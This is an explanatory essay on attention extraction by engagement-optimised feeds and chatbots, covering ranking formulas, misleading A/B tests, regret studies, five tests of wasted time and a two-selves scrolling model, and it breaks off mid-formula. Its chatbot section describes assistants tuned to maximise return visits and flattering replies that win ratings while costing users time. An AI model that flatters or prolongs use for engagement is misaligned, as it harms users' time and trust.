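# Attention extraction and wasted user time as harms of engagement-optimised AI

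## Attention as a scarce resource and how software competes for it

Many widely used computer services choose what to show each person by predicting what will keep that person using them. Video feeds and social networks work this way, and developers can tune chatbots to do the same. These services are part of the attention economy, the market where companies compete for people's limited attention and earn money from it, mostly through advertising. Critics accuse them of attention extraction, taking more of a person's time or attention than serves that person, for the benefit of the service. It is harder to say when the lost time is itself a harm if the service has not deceived anyone or made anyone ill, because people open these apps freely and often enjoy them.

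People worldwide spend an average of 19 hours 18 minutes a week on social media and short video, or about 2 hours 45 minutes a day, according to the Turkish newspaper Güneş in *Dünya ortalamasını 7 saat aştık! Haftada 26 saat sosyal medyadayız* (2026). Güneş took the figure from the latest yearly report on internet use by the media-monitoring company Meltwater and the agency We Are Social. Adults in the United States reported somewhat less, at 2.4 hours a day on social media in the third quarter of 2025, down from 2.7 in 2023 (S&P Global, 2025). Over the same period, use among Generation Z, the youngest adults, rose from 4.5 hours to 5.1. Meltwater's *Digital 2027 Report* (2026) found that one person in three worldwide uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, but this figure does not measure how long they use it.

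Recorded time on a service is also a loose measure of attention and may overstate it considerably. British and American adults consume almost 11 hours of media a day, according to figures from the research firm Ampere Analysis in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), but the total counts overlapping use, such as using a phone in front of the television. A third of YouTube users say they turn to it when they "want something on in the background".

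### Simon's argument

The idea that attention is scarce in an economic sense goes back to "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes it at length. Simon drew an analogy with his neighbours' pet rabbits, which make lettuce scarce as they multiply. Information likewise uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Somebody then has to decide how to allocate that attention.

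People were already complaining about information overload. Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World* (2018) credits Simon with shifting the discussion from the supply of information to the recipient's attention. Simon argued that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. Friends who worked out what a newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it, were alarmed but did not cancel their subscriptions. A free service charges no money, so what users give up for it is mostly their time.

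Simon also drew from this the design rule that an information system relieves its users only if it takes in more information than it gives out. A good system for a manager reduces the time the manager must spend receiving information. A recommender system, meaning software that selects and orders the items each user sees, takes in far more than it gives out, since it goes through an enormous stock and shows the user a few dozen items. But Simon wanted the filter to save the reader's time, and a company that makes money from that time has a reason to build a filter that keeps the reader occupied.

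### How attention becomes revenue

Software competes for attention because of advertising. In *Against Engagement*, the law professors Richards and Hartzog (2024) write that "more engagement equals more ads watched equals more revenue". Engagement here means recorded use of a service, such as clicks, likes, replies, session length and return visits. Broadcast television made money the same way, as they acknowledge, but an online service can measure each viewer separately and adjust what that viewer sees next.

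Michel and Gandon (2024), in *Pay Attention*, describe users as the producers in the attention market, because their attention is the resource. On this account, someone who feels like a customer is closer to a supplier. The other parties are creators, who provide the material that captures attention; brokers, who trade it; and the large platforms, which consume it.

The exchange between an app and its users can be lopsided. Suppose a video app has 100 million daily users, shows one advertisement every two minutes and earns half a cent for each. If every user stays ten minutes longer each day, the app shows each of them five more advertisements and earns another 2.5 cents per person. This adds $2.5 million a day, or roughly $900 million a year. Each user gives up about 61 hours a year, from which the company earns about nine dollars, or 15 cents an hour. The company earns the same amount whether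 the user would have valued the best other use of each hour (its opportunity cost) at nothing or at thirty dollars. Everyone may be better off if users enjoyed the extra viewing, but the company's revenue does not depend on whether they did.

More use also produces more data, and better data makes advertising easier to target, which raises the return on keeping people longer. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and that investors reward companies that can deliver large audiences.

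### The optimisation loop

Engagement optimisation means choosing content, design or model behaviour because it is predicted to raise engagement. Moehring and colleagues describe this for a feed as a process that runs each time the app needs something to show.

A platform ranks items using a log of what the user clicked, liked, shared or replied to, how long each video played, and how long the user paused on a post. Machine-learning models trained on such logs estimate how likely the user is to take each kind of action on an item. The platform first removes material that breaks its rules, then selects candidates from a stock that can run to billions of items, using a quick method that takes little computation. It scores the candidates and sorts them by score. Finally, it adjusts the order, for instance to avoid showing five similar videos in a row.

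In the traditional design the score is a weighted sum of the predictions:

score = (weight for likes × probability of a like) + (weight for comments × probability of a comment) + (weight for watching × expected minutes watched)

With invented weights of 1 for a like, 5 for a comment and 1 for each minute of viewing, a repair tutorial with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and an expected viewing time of one minute scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 1.00 = 1.15. A clip of two strangers quarrelling, with a 4% chance of a like, a 6% chance of a comment and an expected 1.2 minutes, scores 0.04 + 0.30 + 1.20 = 1.54, so it ranks above the tutorial. The score doesn't include whether the viewer will be glad to have seen the item. A company could add such a term, since models can also predict how users would answer a survey question about an item, but clicks are far easier to collect than survey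 answers. Moehring and colleagues report that TikTok's recommender has two key metrics, retention (whether people keep coming back) and time spent.

The platform then logs the user's reaction and uses it in the next round of predictions. Michel and Gandon call this a self-reinforcing recommendation loop, and they point out that the reactions depend partly on what the platform offered and which buttons it provided. They also note that the algorithm finds features of content that happen to work without identifying a psychological weakness as such, though a psychologist looking at the result might recognise one being exploited. So a system can extract attention without anyone at the company having planned it, although people there did choose the metric and set the weights.

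### What an A/B test can miss

Engineers also keep changing the system's weights, notifications and layout, and they use A/B tests to choose between versions. They randomly assign users to the old or new version, compare the groups on a metric after a week or two, and keep the version that does better. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups is very likely the effect of the change. This makes A/B tests one of the best ways to measure how a change affects the metric.

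A hypothetical video app stops after each video and waits for the user to pick another. Its team considers adding autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. Autoplay is a standard example of attention-capture design, meaning interface features that increase time or visits against the user's will. As Michel and Gandon describe it, users must now act to stop rather than to continue. The team gives autoplay to 1,000 users and leaves another 1,000 with the old version, which they use for an average of 40 minutes a day. Of the users with autoplay, 600 end up watching for 15 minutes more than they otherwise would and are annoyed with themselves afterwards. The other 400 find the feature irritating and close the app five minutes sooner. The average change is 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 5 = 7 minutes. All 1,000 users with autoplay would prefer the old version, but the team keeps the feature because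 average use is 47 minutes with it and 40 without.

The error came from the metric, not the randomisation. If the team had asked both groups which version they wanted, the same test would have led them to drop the feature.

Scale makes the problem harder to see, because large tests can detect changes in use that are too small for users to notice. A test with a million users in each group can detect a difference of about seven seconds a day if daily use has a standard deviation of 40 minutes across users. If the gains add up, a hundred changes that each add ten seconds would increase daily use by nearly 17 minutes, without anyone having decided to take that much time.

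Moehring and colleagues want platforms to exempt a "holdout" group of users from design changes for twelve months or more, to reveal slow and cumulative effects. Companies have some interest in the long run, since a bored or disgusted user may leave. But a year-long test that measures only minutes would still count those 17 minutes as a success, which is presumably why the researchers also want platforms to publish how they measure long-term value to users.

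### What people do and what they say

Using engagement as a target relies on the assumption that what people do shows what they want, which economists call revealed preference. The alternative is stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. The two often differ. In a 2018 company note that Moehring and colleagues quote, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the platform's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

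A dispute from September 2026 is similar. *About Half of U.S. Smartphone Owners Say They Spend Too Much Time* (Heer, 2026) compares a Pew Research Center survey with an article in the newsletter of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In the survey, just over half of American adults said they spent too much time on their smartphone, about a third said the amount was about right, and 3% said too little. Among smartphone owners aged 18 to 29, 70% said too much. The newsletter, by contrast, argued that billions of people use social media by choice and that time on Instagram keeps rising despite many rivals, so users must like it. Heer notes that the firm invested in Facebook and Instagram and that Marc Andreessen sits on the board of Meta, which owns them.

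The conflict of interest does not make the argument wrong, and the survey has its own weakness. It is easy to say "too much", and Heer concedes that people may have learned to disapprove of their own phones. People also use their phones for maps and messages from family. But the newsletter's evidence shows only whether people use the service and how long they stay, not whether they wanted the last half hour. A person can be glad that Instagram exists, open it daily, and regret most of the time they spend on it after eleven at night. Economists use the term "self-control problem" for the gap between the use people plan or approve of and the use they give in to in the moment. When people have this problem, their behaviour is not a reliable record of their preferences.

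Moehring and colleagues sort behavioural signals by how deliberate they are. Saving an article for later or writing a long comment usually takes some thought, while a pause over a post may mean interest, disgust or an interruption. They would keep personalised feeds but rely on the deliberate signals, which seems more promising than discarding behavioural data altogether.

### Tuning a chatbot the same way

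A chatbot writes replies instead of ranking existing items, but a developer can optimise it in much the same way. Users rate replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or paid raters choose the better of two. The developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then adjusts the chatbot until its replies earn higher predicted ratings. If the second model instead predicts how likely the user is to send another message or come back tomorrow, the same process optimises the chatbot for engagement.

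Users rate one reply at a time, as they read it, so ratings can miss wasted time even though they record an opinion and seem safer than clicks. Flattering replies can win every comparison and still leave the user regretting the evening spent on them.

Developers can run the same retention tests on AI models as on other software, giving two versions to random groups and keeping the one that brings more people back after a week. They can also encourage use through design features, such as a question at the end of every reply, a notification after a day's silence, a named character, or a memory of earlier conversations. Most of these features have honest uses. Memory saves people from explaining themselves twice, and the model may need to ask a question to do the task properly.

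A company that sells chatbot subscriptions for a flat fee wants people to keep subscribing, but it has less reason to want long sessions. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for three hours, and the company pays for the computing power used in every reply. Advertising inside the chatbot would give the company the same incentive to prolong use that social media companies have with their feeds.

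### Lost time and the harms that travel with it

Most criticism of these systems focuses on harms other than lost time. Michel and Gandon worry chiefly about polarisation, false information and the health of democracies. Richards and Hartzog do give "attention theft" its own heading, alongside headings for privacy, for mental health and relationships, and for the public sphere. Moehring and colleagues come close to treating lost time as a harm in itself with a category they call unwanted or harmful usage, where the total does damage even if no single item is objectionable. But their examples are addiction, lost sleep and lower well-being, so they count the hours as harmful because of their effects.

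Losing time to software is a separate harm from being affected by its content. A cruel message can do damage in ten seconds, while someone who meant to watch cooking videos for ten minutes and watched for an hour has lost fifty minutes, even though the videos may have left their mood and politics unchanged. Research on whether social media polarises whole societies has had mixed results, as Moehring and colleagues say, but the case about lost time does not depend on the outcome. Lost time is hardest to separate from other harms when it comes out of sleep, because an hour taken from a teenager's night soon becomes a health problem too.

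The harm is also harder to show if only lost time counts. PPC Land's *Social media reaches 68.7% of global population* reports that "filling spare time" was the second-biggest motivation for using social media in Digital 2026, the previous edition of Meltwater and We Are Social's yearly report, behind keeping in touch with friends and family. Someone who fills twenty minutes at a bus stop has given up very little, but the same twenty minutes at midnight may be a real loss. A company's log records both as twenty minutes, so any claim that time was wasted needs a way to judge what the time was worth that doesn't come from the log.

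## Five tests for whether time on a service was wasted

Writers on the attention economy use at least five tests for whether time was wasted, often without saying which one they mean:

1. The plan test: the user stayed longer than they had planned, or longer than they consider ideal.
2. The regret test: the user looks back and wishes they had spent the time differently.
3. The alternatives test: the time was worth less to the user than the best other thing they could have done with it.
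4. The bypass test: the service got the time by means that go around the user's choice, such as hiding the clock.
5. The crowd test: the user took part only because other people do, and would prefer that nobody did.

In bad cases the tests agree, which makes them easy to confuse. They come apart on an ordinary evening.

### One evening, five totals

Suppose a woman opens a video app at 10 p.m., planning to watch for 30 minutes, and closes it at 11:30. She has put some washing on and can't go to bed until it finishes at 11:10. Until then, there is nothing else in the flat she would rather do than use her phone.

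| Time | What she does | Minutes | Tests the time fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:20 | Watches the cooking videos she came for | 20 | None |
| 10:20–10:30 | Catches up on a talent show that bores her, because her colleagues all follow it | 10 | Crowd |
| 10:30–10:55 | Sits through dull videos that start automatically | 25 | Plan, regret, bypass |
| 10:55–11:10 | Swaps messages with her sister | 15 | Plan |
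| 11:10–11:30 | Searches for holiday videos and watches them instead of sleeping | 20 | Plan, regret, alternatives |

She wasted 60 minutes by the plan test, 45 by the regret test, 25 by the bypass test, 20 by the alternatives test and 10 by the crowd test. Seventy of the 90 minutes fail at least one test, and no minute fails all five.

The messages to her sister broke her plan, but she is glad she sent them, and people often have good reasons to change a plan. She lost little by watching the dull videos, since she was stuck waiting anyway, yet she dislikes having let them run. Nobody bypassed her choice after 11:10, when she typed the search herself. The talent show fell within her planned half hour and was worth watching because her colleagues would talk about it, so only the crowd test counts it as wasted time.

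The totals also depend on the details of each test. If she considers 15 minutes a night ideal, she overran by 75 minutes rather than 60. Minutes are a poor unit for the alternatives test, where the loss is the value of the best alternative minus the value of the time on the service. If 20 minutes of sleep were worth $4 to her and the holiday videos were worth $1, she lost $3. The company earned five cents from the same 20 minutes, at the rate of 15 cents an hour from the earlier advertising example.

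### Overrunning a plan and regretting it

Economists often describe the plan test as a conflict between two selves, one that plans and one that gives in. Two small studies measured how closely breaking a plan is associated with regret.

In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, through their phones for a week. After closing a social media app, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they regretted the session and whether they had spent less or more time than they intended. Across 1,445 sessions, the average regret was 3.46, slightly below the midpoint. Half of the sessions lasted less than a minute and a half, so most of the ratings concern sessions far shorter than an evening.

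Regret correlated more strongly with staying longer than intended (0.48) than with session length (0.20). When the researchers put both into one statistical model, the effect of length halved and the effect of overrunning barely changed. They classed 34% of sessions as regretful, meaning that participants rated them above their own median for regret, so the figure does not show that people regretted a third of their use.

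Participants reported their intentions only after the session, when they also reported their regret, which weakens the evidence for a link between the two. Someone who feels bad about a session may remember having planned a shorter one.

In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) instead asked about intentions at the start of a session. Their study app sampled the phone use of 17 adults in the United States for a week. When a participant opened another app, the study app prompted them for their reason, then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, participants reviewed the screenshots and rated how far they agreed that they regretted each session. They rated 3,946 sessions, covering all kinds of phone use.

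Participants regretted using an app most when they had opened it with no specific goal, second most when they had come to browse social media, and least when they had come to get something done. The researchers also had a language model label 34,313 screenshots from the social media apps by activity. Participants most regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended posts or comment threads, and regretted searching and messaging less.

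Guo and colleagues also studied people who drifted from what they came to do. When participants opened a social media app to communicate, only 37% of the screenshots showed them doing so. But drifting made little difference to their regret, which averaged 3.02 out of 7 when they drifted and 2.87 when they did not. People who came to browse averaged 3.95, even though they did roughly what they set out to do. A researcher who used only the plan test would have wrongly ranked the sidetracked sessions as more wasteful than the browsing sessions.

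The two studies, with 17 and 21 participants, were too small to show what share of all social media time people regret. Regret may be more useful for comparing designs. If people overstate their regret by about the same amount under two versions of a feed, the difference in reported regret is still informative. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes independent surveys of regret to check whether a feed serves its users' long-term preferences.

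### What the time could have been

The alternatives test comes closest to what an economist means by a loss, but it is hard to run because nobody can observe what the user would have done instead. One approach is to look at times when the best alternative is fairly obvious, such as when people would otherwise be asleep. Ahmed and colleagues found that participants regretted sessions between midnight and 10 a.m. more than daytime ones, by about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale after allowing for session length. They expected a similar rise in regret when people came to social media straight from a work app, but although the estimate was in that direction, it was too uncertain to rely on.

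Another approach is to ask people what they would rather have done with the time. Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner (2022) did this with a questionnaire about phone use that people regretted. Respondents tended to prefer leisure to work, favouring relaxation and self-care for gaps of 10 to 20 minutes and social or outdoor activities for longer ones.

Time can be wasted even when the user has no tempting alternative, because they don't want the video they are watching. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, call this "tolerance": someone clicks out of curiosity, realises they aren't interested and carries on anyway. In surveys of 6,644 and 3,864 people, they found that it was a recurring source of wasted time and frustration. They then changed the recommender on a video platform with millions of users so that it no longer treated such viewing as ordinary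 interest. The next-day return rate rose by up to 0.67%. The platform had apparently been wasting its users' time to its own detriment, so this waste hardly counts as attention extraction.

For the crowd test, researchers have to ask or test what people would choose if everyone around them stopped too, since a person who quits alone gets the time back but loses the company. Some features add to the pressure to take part. Ilczuk (2026), in *The Harmful Nature of the Attention Economy*, describes how chat apps show when someone has read a message or is typing a reply, which can make people feel obliged to answer for fear of exclusion.

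### Designs that go around a choice

The bypass test concerns how a service got a user's time, regardless of what that time was worth. Designers have long catalogued "dark patterns", interface tricks that lead people to act against their own interests, but most of those listed take money or personal data. According to *Defining and Identifying Attention Capture Deceptive Designs in Digital Interfaces* (Monge Roffarello, Lukoff and De Russis, 2023), only one of the twelve patterns in the designer Harry Brignull's original list involved time and attention.

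A review of 43 papers defines an attention-capture pattern as a recurring interface design that exploits psychological vulnerabilities to hold attention. These patterns often lead users to lose track of their goals, lose their sense of time and control, and feel regret later. The review lists eleven of them.

Three of them (autoplay, infinite scroll and "time fog") remove the points at which people would naturally stop. Infinite scroll keeps loading posts at the bottom of the page, and time fog makes it harder to notice how long one has been watching, for example by hiding the phone's clock. Other patterns bring people back. "Recapture" notifications are about posts they have never interacted with, and fake social notifications are made to look as if they come from another user. In "playing by appointment", people lose points or achievements if they don't return at set times, and in "grinding",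 they have to repeat a task to unlock a reward.

Pull-to-refresh works a little like a slot machine, because each swipe may or may not bring up something good. The list also includes "guilty pleasure" recommendations and advertisements disguised as ordinary posts. In the last pattern, the "attentional roach motel", a service is easy to join and very hard to leave. Ilczuk's example is Facebook. Even after a user completes the many steps to delete an account, the company only freezes it for 30 days, and the user can easily reverse the decision.

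The patterns do not all bypass choice to the same degree. A disguised advertisement deceives people, while a guilty-pleasure recommendation only tempts them, and someone who gives in to temptation has still, in a sense, chosen. Monge Roffarello and colleagues acknowledge that some patterns work by deception and others by seduction, but put both under one heading. Their definition also lists regret and lost time as typical effects. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but researchers who want to test whether autoplay causes regret can't include regret in its definition.

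Whether a feature bypasses choice also depends on why the person came. In an earlier study of YouTube that Monge Roffarello and colleagues cite, participants said recommendations reduced their sense of control in 77% of cases and supported it in the other 23%, because they wanted to lean back and let YouTube choose. It also matters where recommendations appear. *Reflect, not Regret* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2021) found that recommendations close to a feature people use on purpose, such as Instagram's search, draw them away from what they came for. It also found that short recommended videos keep people watching "just a bit more".

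### Attention theft and freedom of attention

The legal scholar Tim Wu uses a stronger term, attention theft. Columbia Political Review's *What Tim Wu’s Addition to the Biden Administration Means for Regulation* gives the definition from his 2017 law review article, the "non-consensual seizure of attention". In an essay from the same year, reposted by Low (2017), Wu starts from the rule that nobody may touch another person's body without permission. He argues that the brain is an intimate part of the body, so strangers should also need permission to seize its attention. He concedes that each intrusion may be only an annoyance, but thinks that together they matter for health and autonomy.

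Wu's clearest examples are captive audiences, such as drivers who have to listen to advertisements from a screen on a petrol pump. They never asked for the screen and get nothing in return. A video app is a harder case because its users open it themselves and get videos in return. The woman in the example consented to the first half hour. People disagree about whether her consent covered the next 25 minutes, when she merely failed to stop the app.

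Richards and Hartzog apply the idea to apps anyway. Their strongest example is notifications, which reach people who are doing something else. Drawing on the journalist Johann Hari's interviews with scientists, they point out that someone who glances at a message for five seconds while doing a tax return also loses the time it takes to refocus. A service's log would record only the five seconds.

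James Williams, a former Google strategist who became a philosopher, judges a service by whether it helps people get where they are trying to go. He compares persuasive technology to a satnav that keeps taking its driver to the wrong destination, which nobody would keep because it increased the miles driven. He distinguishes between the attention people need for the task at hand, the attention they need to pursue their longer-term goals, and the capacity to reflect on which goals to have. In *Stand Out of Our Light*, he argues that even distractions that look minor "undermine the integrity of the human will". On this view, freedom of attention comes before freedom of thought and speech, because people cannot use those freedoms if they cannot direct their own minds.

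This explains why losing an hour a night might matter more than the sum of the hours. Someone who keeps losing the time they would have spent practising the guitar may eventually stop thinking of themselves as a person who plays. But this is difficult to test. People pick up new goals from feeds as well as losing old ones, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a would-be guitarist who now spends every evening on cooking videos has been distracted or has found something better.

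### Do people have a right to their attention?

People can lose time without anyone having done wrong, so philosophers also debate whether the companies wrong their users. Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez argue in *Ethics of the Attention Economy* (2021) that companies which addict users to social media harm them in a demeaning and exploitative way. Unlike a cigarette, a feed adapts to each user's behaviour, so users help to make it addictive.

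This argument depends on how many users are addicted, and on whether addiction is the right word. Ilczuk, who draws on Bhargava and Velasquez, accepts that researchers have not settled whether social media use causes psychological harm, or whether any effect is large enough to matter. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described addictive chatbot use. They acknowledge that critics doubt whether "AI chatbot addiction" is a valid concept, because there is too little evidence that it impairs people's lives. The Reddit entries are good evidence that some people struggle to stop, but they cannot show how many. In any case, Bhargava and Velasquez's argument does not cover the larger group of people who stay an hour longer than they intended and then stop.

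In *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?* (2020), Clinton Castro and Adam Pham criticise the attention economy using the philosopher Debra Satz's idea of a noxious market, and their argument doesn't depend on anyone being addicted. A market can be noxious because it seriously harms its participants or society, because some participants know too little about what they are trading or have too little control over it, or because it exploits their vulnerability. Castro and Pham argue that the attention economy has these faults. The point about knowledge seems the most convincing. A person who opens a feed can't know whether they will spend five minutes or ninety on it, whereas a person who buys a cinema ticket knows roughly how long the film is. The claim of serious harm is weaker for now because the evidence is unsettled, as Ilczuk describes.

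Bartek Chomanski, in *Mental Integrity in the Attention Economy* (2023), asks whether it is wrong to direct people's attention in ways they would not choose, and whether anyone who thinks so must condemn much of digital commerce. Sceptics of a right to attention can press the second question by pointing out that buskers, shop windows and crying babies all take people's attention without their consent. A right strong enough to rule out autoplay seems to rule out the busker too, and weakening it to allow the busker may also allow a feed that the user chose to open.

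One reply is that the busker doesn't study each passer-by and adjust the song to stop them leaving. That is a real difference, but it suggests a complaint about manipulation, which needs no separate right to attention. In an earlier paper, *The Missing Ingredient in the Case for Regulating Big Tech* (2021), Chomanski objects that those who want the state to step in assume managers will follow their own interests, but seldom ask whether lawmakers and regulators will do the same. This is an objection to particular remedies, and users' time may still be wasted even if no regulator can be trusted to protect it.

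### Four objections

The most common objection to the idea of wasted time is that leisure doesn't need to produce anything. That is true, and the five tests don't require it to. An hour of silly videos passes all of them if the person planned it, enjoyed it and had nothing better to do. The objection does apply to people who assume that the best alternative to scrolling must be exercise or study. When Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner asked about alternatives, most people had other kinds of leisure in mind.

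A more serious problem is that regret can be moralistic. For *Why we feel regret and guilt about using digital technology*, Schoetensack, Ogden and colleagues (2026) interviewed 150 people in six European countries about their free time. The interviewers did not ask about guilt or regret, but many participants brought them up. They called short videos "low-brow" and said reading a book was a better way to spend an evening. One woman said she really enjoyed scrolling on TikTok, then mentioned "the talk about it being bad for one's mental health". Others worried about health effects they had only heard about. The researchers conclude that reducing such guilt may require changing how the media portray technology as well as changing the apps.

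So some regret, though probably not all of it, comes from other people's opinions rather than from the evening itself. If participants simply felt guilty about pleasure, Guo and colleagues should have found more regret after entertainment than after looking for information, but they found no significant difference.

Regret measured soon after use can also be too low. Guo and colleagues cite Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec's finding that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. A survey the same evening may record that someone regrets watching too many videos, but it will miss their regret ten years later at never having learned the guitar.

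The plan, regret, alternatives and crowd tests all use the person's own plans and values, so a researcher who reports that someone stayed an hour longer than they wanted is not overruling them. This answers the objection that it is paternalistic to call someone else's choice wasteful. Richards and Hartzog add that companies use design and behavioural science to shape what users do, so it "rings hollow" to defend the result as the users' free choice. This goes a little too far, since supermarkets also arrange their shelves to influence customers, who still mostly buy food they want.

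Paternalism is a better objection to rules that apply to everyone. A ban on autoplay would help the woman at 10:30 and annoy someone who plays music videos while working. An autoplay setting that is easy to find and turn off avoids most of this conflict, although people who have to turn it off at the moment of temptation may not manage it.

Finally, television and novels hold attention too. Novelists write cliffhangers so that readers will start another chapter late at night, and few people think of this as a harm. Being absorbed is not the problem. Monge Roffarello and colleagues note that people also lose themselves in films, in daydreams and in work that is going well. The tests also apply to older media. Someone who planned to watch one episode and watched four has overrun their plan, however good the series was.

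The differences are of degree, but they are not trivial. A novel ends, and its author can't rewrite the next chapter when a reader's attention slips. The people Schoetensack and colleagues interviewed were somewhat more likely to think they could have put the time to better use after doomscrolling or short videos than after films, television programmes or podcasts, which change more slowly and have a clear end.

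## A mathematical model of why longer sessions can leave users worse off

The plan test counts the time people spend beyond what they wanted, and the alternatives test measures what that time was worth elsewhere. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, combine the two ideas in a mathematical model of someone scrolling through a feed. They use it to explain how a company that sincerely wants to please its users can lengthen their sessions and leave them worse off.

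### Two selves and a feed

Kleinberg and colleagues split the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app in the first place. Items arrive one at a time, and four numbers describe what happens:

- *v* is the average value the reflective self gets from an item while still interested.
- *W* is the opportunity cost of the time an item takes.
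- *q*, the "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective self still has something to gain from another.
- *p*, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This interest continues after each item with probability *q*, so the phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, or ten if *q* is 0.9. Each item brings *v* and takes time worth *W*, so the phase has an average net value of (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*).

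In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't stop until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. If *p* is 0.8, the chance of at least one extra item is 0.8, the chance of at least two is 0.64, and so on, which adds up to an average of four. The general formula is *p*/(1 − *p*). These items bring the reflective self nothing, and each still costs *W*. Adding the two phases gives:

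expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

A rise in *p* makes the session longer and the user worse off. With *W* = 1, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.9, the results are:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

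At *p* = 10/11, half the session is unwanted, and the user gains nothing overall from opening the app. If *p* rises any further, expected utility becomes negative, the reflective self stays away, and the average session drops from 20 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people suddenly deleting an account they had been using heavily.

In the model, a longer session can leave users worse off than a shorter one, but on average never worse off than they would be without the app. This limit holds only because the users in the model know in advance what to expect from using it.

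### Why session length misleads a well-meaning company

Kleinberg and colleagues leave advertising out of their model. The company wants only to make users happy, but it can't observe utility, so it relies on session length. If its engineers can change only how moreish the feed is (*p*), every increase lengthens sessions and so looks like an improvement in an A/B test. The engineers will raise *p* to the point where users gain nothing and stop there, because any further increase would make users quit. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed would make the same mistake if the plug-in used the same data. The researchers compare this to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

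But better content also lengthens sessions. A feed with *q* = 0.95 and no moreishness produces an average session of 20 items and a utility of 20, while the feed in the last row of the table produces the same average session length and a utility of zero.

Even a full record of session lengths would not always show whether users are better off, because *p* and *q* affect session length in the same way. If a company lowers *q* from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises *p* from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions still average 14 items, with the same spread of lengths. But if each item is worth 3, utility falls from 16 to 1.

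The company needs other information, which it could get by asking users how much they had wanted to watch. If they wanted 10 items and watched 14, the gap of four implies that *p* is 0.8. It could also check how many people open the app, since longer sessions among a shrinking number of visitors suggest moreishness.

A platform can also insert break reminders and see who leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder as an item with little value and little pull, which gives the reflective self a chance to stop. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder with no value, no pull and no effect on the user's interest. In the feed with *p* = 10/11, this shortens the average session from 20 items to 15.6 and raises utility from 0 to 4.4. In the feed with no moreishness, it lowers utility from 10 to 8.9, because the reminders only interrupt the user.

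*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a very different result from a randomised experiment on a large short-video service. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the service promoted short videos of celebrities encouraging people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for several weeks afterwards. The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content and learned to show them more when they responded to the reminders.

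The reminders were evidently attractive videos themselves, so this was a poor test of a neutral pause. It does show that a feed can change in response to an intervention, whereas the feed in the model stays the same. Luo and colleagues infer from what people watched that the feed came to match users' tastes better, but a feed that was harder to stop watching could have produced the same increase.

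### When engagement and welfare rise together

Longer sessions leave users better off when they come from better content. If the items have no moreishness, raising both their value and their span increases session length and utility.

Perhaps more often, the qualities that make a video hard to leave also make it more enjoyable. Suppose that the value of each item rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + *p*. Utility then climbs from 10 at *p* = 0 to 14.7 at *p* = 0.68, before falling to zero at *p* = 0.95. Session length rises throughout, from 10 items to about 29.5. A company that maximised session length would therefore make its items much too moreish, but one that removed everything moreish would also leave its users worse off than they would be at *p* = 0.68.

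Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is not the best one for users, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span with less value per item. The second case involves no failure of self-control. For example, a feed might spread the explanation of a repair over a long series when one short video would be enough. With *v* = 1.3, *q* = 0.95 and *p* = 0, the user watches 20 items for a utility of 6, compared with ten items and a utility of 10 in the original example. Each instalment is worth slightly more than the alternative, so the user chooses to watch them all. Because the user never watches more than planned, a study that looked only for broken plans would miss this loss.

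Session length is a fairly safe guide to how much users benefit when none of the content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a feed to salad, which a host can keep refilling. They did not estimate *p* or *q* for any real service, so the model can't be used to identify which services have feeds like this.

### Inferring value from return visits

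People may open an app more deliberately than they stay on it, so return visits might show better than session length whether they value it. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) built a method on this idea at Meta, described in *System-2 Recommenders*. The method assumes that each session raises the chance of another visit in two ways, through impulse, whose effect fades quickly, and through lasting value, whose effect fades slowly. A company that knows what each session contained and when the user came back can try to separate the two effects.

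In their model, the rate at which a user returns is a base rate plus a contribution from every past session:

contribution = *a*₁*b*₁e^(−*b*₁*s*) + *a*₂*b*₂e^(−*b*₂*s*)

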